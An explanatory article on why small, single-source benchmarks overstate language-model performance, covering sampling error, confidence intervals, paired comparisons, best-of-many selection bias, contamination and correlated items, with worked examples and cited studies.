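# How Small, Single-Source Benchmarks Overstate Language-Model Performance, and What Dataset Curation Can Do About It

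## What a benchmark score measures

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a scoring rule. Researchers, developers and buyers use benchmarks to measure and compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that gave surveyors a reference point for heights. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern practice to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA began to judge the projects it funded on shared problems, with test data that the competing systems had not seen. Much benchmarking now focuses on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Developers report benchmark scores when they announce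 new models, and the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

Suppose an accounting firm wants a language model to answer its clients' tax questions. A vendor's model has correctly answered 80 of 100 questions from a professional tax exam, and the firm's buyer takes this to mean "80% on this kind of work". Each of the 100 questions is an item, and the exam is the source, which is where the benchmark's makers got the items. The target population is the full set of cases the buyer wants to know about, in this case all the tax questions that clients will bring to the firm. The score is the share of items the model got right, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score.

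The exam shows only that the model got 80 of these questions right. The buyer cares about other questions, so has to use the score as an estimate of how the model would do on those. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats evaluation as the standard statistical problem of inferring a population average from a sample.

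Evaluators often don't specify which population a score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes names for measures of performance on two possible populations. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include uncertainty about which questions were included in the test. The accountants' buyer generalizes further than either measure does. Reading the score as "80% on this kind of work" extends a result on a hundred exam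 questions to all similar exam questions, and then to client enquiries, which are a different kind of task.

### Three assumptions behind the buyer's reading

The buyer's reading holds only if the test has enough items, the items represent the work, and neither the model nor its developers have already adapted to them. Freiesleben and Zezulka list nearly the same conditions for treating a test score as a measure of general performance. They add that weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. For instance, some dependence between the test and the model may only require more test items.

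A test with too few items is prone to large sampling error, the chance difference between a model's score on the sampled items and the score it would get on the whole target population. A model that got 80 out of 100 questions right might have got 75 or 85 on a different hundred of the same kind. Adding items reduces this error, but slowly. How many are enough depends on what the buyer wants to find out. Telling an 80% model from a 40% model takes far fewer questions than telling it from a 79% model.

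A benchmark has an unrepresentative mix when its items differ systematically from the target population, and adding more such items does not help. If easy cases are over-represented, for example, the score rises. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that pupils sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a benchmark made of them is poor evidence of how a model handles large numbers. Ten thousand tax exam questions would likewise measure exam performance very precisely but leave performance on the client enquiries about as uncertain as before. The assumption that items are representative is also hard to verify. In its strict statistical form, it requires the items to be independent draws from a single population, and Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can test that directly. It works more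 as a guide to collecting the data.

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to test a model and the cases people later use it for. A shift of domain changes the subject or setting, as when accountants use a model tested on accounting questions for questions about employment law. A shift of language changes the human or programming language, as when clients write in Portuguese to a model tested in English. A shift over time changes the period the cases come from, as when clients ask about tax rules introduced after the test was written. Performance does not necessarily fall after a shift, but the old score is no longer enough to establish how well the model performs.

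The remaining assumption is that the model has not been fitted to the test. One way this assumption can fail is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Developers gather much of that data in bulk from the web, where many benchmarks are also available, and Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. A model can also fit a test without having been trained on any of its items, because developers who work for years to improve on a popular benchmark end up with techniques that suit that benchmark in particular.

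In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such tuning can raise a model's score. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained a model further on a mixture of conversations, varying the share that came from the site. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with questions of the same type, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, so they had a stake in the result.

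### When noise becomes overstatement

Small size alone makes a score imprecise, but doesn't bias it upward. If the hundred tax questions are a random draw from the target population, the score from an exam fixed in advance is about as likely to be too low as too high, and the scores from many such exams would average out to the model's true rate. Scores overstate performance when the items are easier than the work, when they were in the model's training data, or when someone has picked the highest of several results.

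Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and gives each version a different hundred-question exam. The best of the ten scores will be about 86% on average, so publishing only that score overstates the model's accuracy by about six points, even though every exam was fair. With a thousand questions per exam, the best score would average about 82%. Scores on small tests vary more by chance, so picking the best one inflates the result more. This is the main way an otherwise sound small benchmark overstates a model's performance.

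In practice, the versions are usually similar and tested on the same questions, so they tend to fail on the same ones, and picking the best version yields a smaller gain. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how much smaller under a range of assumptions about how similar the versions are. In their scenarios, the best of 27 related versions needs as large a lead to count as evidence as the best of 5 to 19 unrelated versions. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see how similar the unpublished versions were.

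The number 27 comes from a real case. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. They also ran a minimal experiment of their own and submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models landed between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so chance easily accounts for the gap. A provider who may withdraw the lower rating still climbs four places with no better a model. (Chatbot Arena collects votes on whatever its visitors ask and has no fixed items, but a limited number of votes produces noise just as a limited number of questions does.)

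A reader who looks only at the top row of a leaderboard makes the same selection, picking the highest of many noisy scores. That score is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect, since a developer with twenty results can announce only the five best.

### Level, ranking and progress

The buyer's claim that the model gets 80% of this work right is about its absolute level of performance. People also use scores to rank models and to argue that models have improved over some period. These claims need different evidence, and a flaw that invalidates one may not invalidate another.

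Level is the most easily distorted, because every easy or familiar item counts directly toward the score. It also depends on the scoring rule. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% does not by itself show that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, has 82% of the intended capability. Someone would first have to establish that the automatic grader's verdicts match the skill in question. Yet the accountants need to know the level to decide how many answers a person must check.

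Real buyers seem warier than the one in the example. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 practitioners in research, policy and industry, all in the United States. The interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. A low score could stop them from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee that they would. Those in product and policy work often built their own tests.

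Benchmarks tend to distort rankings less than scores. When two models take the same test, an easy question tends to raise both their scores, so much of the distortion cancels out in the difference between them. *EvalBuilder* (2026) notes that a benchmark can therefore rank models correctly while shifting all their scores or compressing the differences between them. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) found a partly similar pattern in language models that write logging code, the statements a program uses to record what it is doing. The same two models led in every programming language,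 but scores varied, as did the exact order of the lower-ranked models.

The protection is weaker for language models in general. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, blames unequal preparation. Nobody outside the developer knows what a language model was trained on, and a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested this idea on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau averaged 0.52 between pairs of benchmarks, so two benchmarks put roughly three out of four pairs of models in the same order. When the researchers trained every model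 on each benchmark's own practice questions before testing it, the average rose to 0.76, or nearly nine pairs in ten.

Unequal preparation thus explains a good part of the disagreement, at least among these models. All of them were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The remedy suits a buyer who plans to train the model further, but a firm that will use the model as it comes still faces the original, less consistent rankings.

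Sampling error also affects rankings, especially between models with similar scores. Yang and Chen examined 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 of the 394 pairs of adjacent models, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to count as statistical evidence that it was better, even assuming that no developer had picked its entry from several undisclosed versions. With so many entries, a difference of one place carries almost no information. Adjacent models may still differ in ability, and models far apart in the table may well differ clearly.

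Researchers claim progress by comparing scores on the same benchmark across years. On ImageNet, the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Error rates also fall on other image datasets, though the exact figures differ. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study in which six learning methods that had raised ImageNet scores brought similar gains on ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

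A progress claim of this kind is sound only if the test stays equally unfamiliar to models from year to year, and it may not. A published test has had more time to enter a later model's training data, and developers have had longer to tune to it. Bean and colleagues judge that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, so the rise probably overstates the improvement by an unknown amount. Scores can also understate improvement near the top of the scale, where models can keep improving while their scores barely move. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that small differences in score are then weak evidence of differences in ability.

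## How far a small test set can mislead

Suppose a model's true accuracy on the target population is p, and each of the n test items is an independent random draw from that population. The model scores 1 on an item with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of an item's score is its average squared distance from p. That distance is 1 − p for a right answer and p for a wrong one, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add up, so the number of correct answers has a variance of np(1 − p). The test score is that number divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n², or p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error, roughly how far a test score typically lands from the true accuracy.

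For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 7.3 percentage points with 30 items, 4 points with 100 and 1.8 points with 500. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. The size of the target population hardly matters, so a hundred random questions are about as informative about ten million client enquiries as about ten thousand. These figures assume that the items are independent, and related items from one source usually make the true error larger.

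### Putting a range around one score

An evaluator doesn't know p, so the usual practice is to put the observed score into the formula and report a 95% confidence interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of that score. For 24 correct answers out of 30, this gives 66% to 94%. Over repeated samples, a sound 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. The 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using it, because it shows that averages of many independent draws approach that distribution.

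Thirty questions may be too few for a confidence interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT). The method fails most visibly when a model answers every question correctly. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) computed these intervals for real models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics exam. Some intervals collapsed to a single point, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

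Researchers simulated tests with known true accuracies to find out how often the usual 95% interval misses. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They ran this set of 80,000 simulated tests, then repeated it five times. At 100 items, the interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed about once in 13 tests instead of once in 20. It did worse on smaller tests, as did the bootstrap, a popular alternative that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results.

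The shortfall at 100 items is mild when averaged over all accuracies, but the formula is least reliable for models that get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

Better intervals are easy to compute. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated at that true accuracy. For 24 out of 30, it runs from about 63% to 90%. At a true accuracy of 63%, the standard error is 8.8 points, so a score of 80% is just within 1.96 standard errors. At 90%, the standard error is only about 5.4 points, so the interval extends less far above the score than below it. For 30 out of 30, the interval runs from 89% to 100%.

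A Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally plausible and updates it with the test results. It gives almost the same ranges for these examples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the intervals from both methods contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, even on very small tests.

A correct interval can still be too wide to be useful. If it includes both 63% and 90%, the accountants from the previous section can't tell how much to check: at 63% they would have to check every answer, while at 90% they might check only a sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations of small evaluations and also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software for analysing such tests reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

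### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose two models take the same 100-question tax exam, and model A gets 80 right while model B gets 72. An evaluator who knows only the totals must treat the scores as independent samples, so their variances add. The 8-point difference then has a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% interval from −4 to 20, which means chance alone could easily explain it.

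An evaluator who has the results for each question can estimate the difference between two models more precisely. Suppose that, on a 100-question test, both models answer 70 questions correctly, only A gets another 10, only B gets another 2, and both miss the remaining 18. The 88 questions on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. If n is the number of questions, q is the share on which the models disagree, and d is the difference between their scores, the standard error of the difference is √((q − d²)/n), or about 3.4 points here. The 95% confidence interval now runs from roughly 1 to 15 points, which excludes zero, so the same results are evidence that A is better.

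A paired comparison looks at the difference between two models' scores on each question. This is more precise than treating the two scores as independent. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so part of the error is common to both scores and cancels in the difference. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons for language models, and Arawjo makes them the default. They require per-question results, so readers can't use them on a leaderboard that publishes only totals.

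Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing, or comparing two models question by question, helps across many benchmarks and more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. When each model answers each question once, the paired difference between two models usually has about the same standard error as a single model's score. Without pairing, the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large, so pairing reduces it roughly as much as doubling the number of questions would.

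Wang also separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Data noise comes from the choice of questions and would exist even if the model always gave the same answers. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction noise.

HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach statistical significance at the conventional 5% level. Pairing the models' results on each problem lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

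### Picking the best result

The errors discussed so far are as likely to raise a model's score as to lower it. As the previous section explained, picking the highest of several scores favors errors that raise it. If ten variants have the same true accuracy and independent results, the normal approximation puts the highest score about 1.5 standard errors above that accuracy on average. The table shows the results for a true accuracy of 80%.

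| Items | Standard error (points) | 95% margin for one score (points) | Average gain from reporting the best of ten (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 | ±14.3 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | ±7.8 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | ±2.5 | 1.9 |

A developer who tests ten versions of a model on 30 items, each version with a true accuracy of 80%, can expect the best one to score about 90%. An exact calculation puts the best score 10.5 points above the true accuracy instead of 11.2, because no score can exceed 100%.

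The number of variants affects the gain less than the size of the test does. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the average gain as 1.03 standard errors for the best of 4 variants and 1.77 for the best of 16. Going from 4 variants to 16 therefore raises the gain by about 70%, while cutting the test to a quarter of its size doubles it. The gain is smaller when the variants are similar, and it halves if their scores have a correlation of 0.75.

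In practice, variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. In Hu and Tang's model, that part is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the variants' true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of the noise they don't share. If s is 2 points and each variant is tested on a separate set of items, only about 7% of the winner's lead over the average variant is real with 30 items per set, compared with about 71% with 1,000.

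Hu and Tang tested the effect under repeated selection. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions in rounds. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a small selection set, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers registered the design in advance and checked the final instructions on 600 items not used for selection. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items exceeded accuracy on the 600 items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 selection items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. These figures are for repeated selection on the same items, so they don't apply directly to a single choice among a few variants.

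Testing on fresh items removes the bias but not the noise. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items not used for selection, the average bias in the reported improvement disappeared, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get more out of a limited supply of fresh items. The method repeatedly splits the items at random, uses one part to decide which candidates to favour and the other to score them, then averages the results. The average estimates how well the selection procedure does on new items, which is what a user will experience.

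Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated how much selection inflates the top score on the leaderboards of 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how much higher the winner scored there than on the full benchmark. They then rescaled the average excess to account for the subset's smaller number of tasks, which gave an estimate of how much luck raised the real winner's score.

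The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of the benchmarks. The two largest estimates, 3.86 and 3.07 points, came from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Inflation also depends on how close the top models are, because luck matters most when it can decide the winner. Two customer-service benchmarks had 114 tasks each, but the estimated inflation was 2.2 points on one and only 0.2 on the other, where the leader was well ahead.

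Xu and colleagues checked their method by splitting each benchmark in half at random 200 times, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score was too high by 2.4 points on average before correction, and the remaining error was 0.7 points. Each half has half the tasks, so these errors are larger than on a full benchmark. They calculate that halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, which is consistent with the standard error formula.

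Inflation of one or two points is much smaller than the 11 points in the example of ten variants. But Xu and colleagues measured only the luck in topping the public table. Their correction does not cover the additional bias that arises if a developer had already picked its entry from several private versions.

### Thirty-question mathematics exams

AIME, an American mathematics competition, became a standard test of reasoning in language models, although its 2024 set has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this set and two others, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance element in a model's answers. They report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest swings on AIME and on another competition set with 40 questions.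 One model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even when averaged over several seeds.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models whose developers had reported progress. Many of these developers had started from the same small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The developers of one series, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points across several mathematics benchmarks. Under identical conditions, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. They found no statistically significant improvement. Of the models trained this way from the same starting model, only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, improved robustly across benchmarks.

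Gains disappeared on the retest, as one would expect if researchers had tried many things on a small test and published what scored well. But the retest doesn't establish that they did this. The original papers used different software, settings and numbers of runs, and an unfair comparison with the starting model could have produced the same result.

Hochlehnert and colleagues sensibly recommend at least ten runs on tests this small, but extra runs reduce only the variation between runs. For a score of 28.7% on 30 questions, the formula gives a single-run standard error of 8.3 points. The starting model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Because variances add, the choice of questions contributes a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the 4.8 points to 1.5 but leaves the 6.7 unchanged. Comparing models on the same questions cancels some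 of this remaining error, though not necessarily all of it.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows how much a model's score can depend on the choice of questions. It breaks down several models' results on AIME exams from 1983 to 2025, with five runs each. Performance varied widely from year to year, and most models did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams than on others. Some exams may have been harder or less familiar from training, but whatever the reason, a single year's score can be unrepresentative of a model's performance on other years' exams. The report also calls accuracy-based analysis of the 30 questions from 2025 "questionable" because models' answers vary between runs.

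Researchers still use AIME in 2026, and some now publish the uncertainty in their scores. *STEPS* (2026), which presents a training method for reasoning models, reports a score of 77.1% on AIME 2024 for one comparison model, with a 95% interval of 62.7% to 89.4% based on resampling the problems. The same model scored 97.3% on MATH-500, with an interval of 96.0% to 98.5%. That interval is narrower because MATH-500 has 500 problems, and also because the score is higher. The researchers do not treat score gaps on AIME alone as significant.

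*CHIMERA* (2026) tests whether a set of synthetic training data improves a small model. On AIME 2026 the model gained 1.8 points, with an interval from −4.3 to 8.1, so the data may have helped or harmed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much larger collection of expert questions, it gained 1.7 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.5. The two gains are nearly equal, but only the second is convincing evidence that the data helped. A small test can still detect a larger effect. The model's 5.3-point gain on AIME 2024 was statistically significant.

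### When a small set is worth having

Good test items are expensive to produce. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, which has around 300 problems. Makers of specialised tests often have to choose between a few hundred carefully made items and thousands of doubtful ones.

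van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, chose the careful items. Their benchmark consists of Dutch word puzzles, each with three clues to different senses of the same word. They started from 97,707 pages of the Dutch Wikipedia that list the meanings of a term. Automatic filters reduced these to 2,087 candidates, and the researchers then checked the rest by hand, discarding puzzles with obscure clues or more than one plausible answer. That left 222 puzzles, of which 200 form the test. They acknowledge that this small number limits statistical power, but consider the trade-off worthwhile.

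Their reasoning is correct when flawed items would bias the score. If 10% of the items in a 1,000-item set have a wrong answer key, so that correct answers to them count as errors, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 72%, with a standard error of only 1.4 points. On 200 clean items it would score 80% on average, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The smaller set is less precise but usually much closer to the truth, and adding more items with the same rate of flaws to the larger set would not remove its bias. If the items are merely a little less interesting, the larger set is the better choice.

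The puzzle benchmark also shows that careful analysis can detect differences between models that total scores would miss. Each model attempted every puzzle six times, with the clues in different orders. Van Noord and Voors treated each model's 1,200 answers as repeated measurements on 200 puzzles, since treating them as independent would overstate their precision, and compared models puzzle by puzzle. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored 39.3% and the runner-up 32.9%. From totals alone, with one answer per puzzle, this 6.4-point gap would be well within the 95% margin of about 9 points. In the paired comparison it was statistically significant, even after a correction for the many pairs of models tested. The difference between a Dutch-adapted model (15.0%) and the model it was based on (14.2%) was not significant.

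Wang argues that the ordinary statistical standards apply once models solve some of a test's tasks and fail others. Some people defend very small tests on the grounds that the tasks are too hard to solve by luck. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, since nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But a test made only of such problems would usually produce no successes and so no information. Reading how a model solved a task can reveal more than a pass or fail, but most benchmarks record only the result.

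Picking the top scorer from several models overstates its accuracy, even when every test item is flawless. If ten models each had a true accuracy of 80% and their results were independent, the highest score on a 200-item test would be about 84% on average.

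## How one source or an easy mix shifts the score

Suppose a model scores 78% on a tax exam in which most questions are easy, but answers only 47% of client enquiries correctly. Adding more exam questions of the same kind would make the 78% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't close the 31-point gap.

### Splitting the gap

An evaluator can sort cases into groups, for example by source or by difficulty. For each group, let p be its share of the benchmark and q its share of the target population. Let a be the model's accuracy on the benchmark's cases in that group, and b its accuracy on the target population's cases in the same group. The expected benchmark score is the sum of pa over all groups, and the accuracy on the target population is the sum of qb. Subtracting the sum of qa from the benchmark score and then adding it back splits the gap in two:

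Σpa − Σqb = Σ(p − q)a + Σq(a − b)

The mix effect, the sum of (p − q)a, arises because the benchmark contains the groups in the wrong proportions. The within-group effect, the sum of q(a − b), arises because the model does better or worse on the benchmark's cases than on similar cases elsewhere.

The tax example has two groups:

| Group | Share of exam (p) | Share of enquiries (q) | Accuracy on exam (a) | Accuracy on enquiries (b) |
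|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 30% | 25% |

The exam score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78%. If the exam had the same mix of questions as the enquiries, the score would be 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30, or 54%, so the mix effect is 24 points. The model is also less accurate on enquiries than on exam questions of the same kind, which lowers the score to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 25, or 47%. The within-group effect is the remaining 7 points.

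An evaluator who knows that 60% of enquiries are hard can correct for the mix without writing new questions, by reweighting the exam results to get 54%. The reweighted estimate is less precise, because it depends heavily on the hard questions. If only 20 of 100 exam questions are hard, its standard error is about 6 points. It is also still 7 points too high, which the evaluator can only discover by testing the model on real enquiries.

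The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a split of this kind in 1955, and economists use a related one, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps. The sizes of the two effects depend on which accuracies the evaluator uses to weight the difference in mix. The calculation above uses the exam accuracies. Using the enquiry accuracies instead gives a mix effect of 22 points and a within-group effect of 9. The choice makes little difference here, but *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows with real and simulated data that it can reverse the conclusion. For instance, if the model got 40% of "easy" enquiries and 60% of "hard" ones right, the mix effect would be +24 points using the exam accuracies and −8 using the enquiry accuracies.

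The size of the mix effect also depends on the choice of groups. If easy enquiries are longer than easy exam questions, grouping by length as well as difficulty could move some of the 7 points into the mix effect.

The formula can't be used if the exam has no questions on some kind of enquiry, because a is then unknown. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates out such cases. In one example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds the model already found hard to predict, or kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia. People with the same characteristics may also have different chances of employment in the two states. To separate these explanations, the method trains a second program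 to guess which state a record came from, then compares the first model's accuracy between states mainly on records that could plausibly have come from either.

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance, shows both effects. It contains 6,690 multiple-choice questions generated from 118 rules that engineers wrote to detect equipment faults. Most questions ask which maintenance action fits a given fault condition. Air handling units, which are part of a building's ventilation, account for 58% of the questions. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 77.8% overall but 73.6% when each of the 16 equipment types counted equally. The researchers kept the imbalance because air handling units are the most common equipment at most sites, but a plant that mainly runs pumps would need a different mix.

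De Silva and colleagues also rewrote the symbolic fault conditions in ordinary prose. Seventeen models lost an average of 4.2 points, with individual losses from 1.8 to 9.6. The underlying questions were the same, so this is a within-group effect. A technician who describes faults in prose should expect somewhat worse answers than the original score suggests.

### Why related items count for less

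Items from one source often share a style, a topic or an author, so a model that misses one is more likely to miss others. This makes a score less precise than the formula for independent items implies.

Suppose a benchmark has n items, with m from each source. Results on two items from the same source have a correlation of r, and results on items from different sources are unrelated. If each item's score has variance v, the total score has a variance of nv from the individual items plus n(m − 1)rv from the pairs within sources. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score, (v/n)(1 + (m − 1)r). The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent items that would give the same precision, is therefore

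n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

With 500 items split equally among ten sources and a correlation of r = 0.1 between results on items from the same source, the effective sample size is 500/5.9, or about 85. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 500 independent items.

A correlation of 0.1 is ordinary in other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations among students taught in the same group between 0 and 0.2. These values describe students, so they are only a rough guide to test questions.

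Adding more items from the same ten sources barely helps. With 5,000 items, the effective sample size rises from 85 to 98, and it can never pass 100. The ceiling is the number of sources divided by r, so for a single source it is 1/r, or ten independent items in this example. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of related items needed for a given effective sample size, which grows without limit as that size approaches the ceiling.

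An evaluator who knows which source each item came from can calculate the standard error from the observed results instead of assuming a value for r. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a clustered standard error for this. For each source, the evaluator adds up the differences between its item scores and the overall average to get a total, D. The clustered standard error is then essentially √(ΣD²)/n. If the model does about equally well on every source, the differences within each source largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. The totals and the standard error are large when the model does well on some sources and badly on others.

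Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same math problems in several languages. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Passages or problems | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Approximate effective sample size |
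|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times the effective sample size.

De Silva and colleagues applied the effective sample size formula to 5,180 of their questions, about 44 per rule. They report a correlation of 0.9 within rules and an effective sample size of about 130. That sample size is probably too low. For a model with 75% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 would make accuracy vary between rules with a standard deviation of about 41 points, but the standard deviation they observed averaged 22. They also computed intervals directly from the results for each rule, which were 3.2 times as wide as ordinary intervals. That width corresponds to about 500 independent questions, still only about a tenth of the number they used.

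Clustered standard errors are unreliable on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 items in which a model's accuracy varied between groups of items. On small tests, intervals based on the clustered standard error contained the true accuracy less often than they should have, as did intervals that ignored the groups. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the variation between groups came close to the stated coverage at every size.

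Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that a simpler method worked when correlation within groups was weaker. The method puts the effective sample size into a Wilson interval or a similar one, then widens it further when there are few groups. Anglin simulated programs that classify texts, with several texts from each writer. With 20 writers and about 30 texts each, one such interval contained the true accuracy 94.7% of the time. But the correlation within writers was only about 0.1, compared with an average of about 0.6 within groups in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, so Anglin's results don't show that the simpler method would have worked there.

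### What a single source cannot reveal

The extra widening in Anglin's method depends on the number of sources minus one. With ten sources, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96. With two sources the multiplier is 12.7, and with one it is undefined, because one source gives no information about how much accuracy varies between sources. The clustered standard error fails more dangerously with one source, because the differences from the overall average must add up to zero, so the formula gives an error of essentially zero.

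The ordinary standard error gives no warning either. Suppose a model's average accuracy across exam boards is 80% and r is 0.1, so its accuracy varies between boards with a standard deviation of about 13 points. An evaluator with 500 questions from one board would calculate a standard error of about 2 points. As an estimate of accuracy across boards, the score actually has a standard error of about 13. The evaluator could borrow a value of r from similar benchmarks, but nothing in the 500 results can confirm it. (How many sources a benchmark needs is a separate question, which depends partly on what each one costs to add.)

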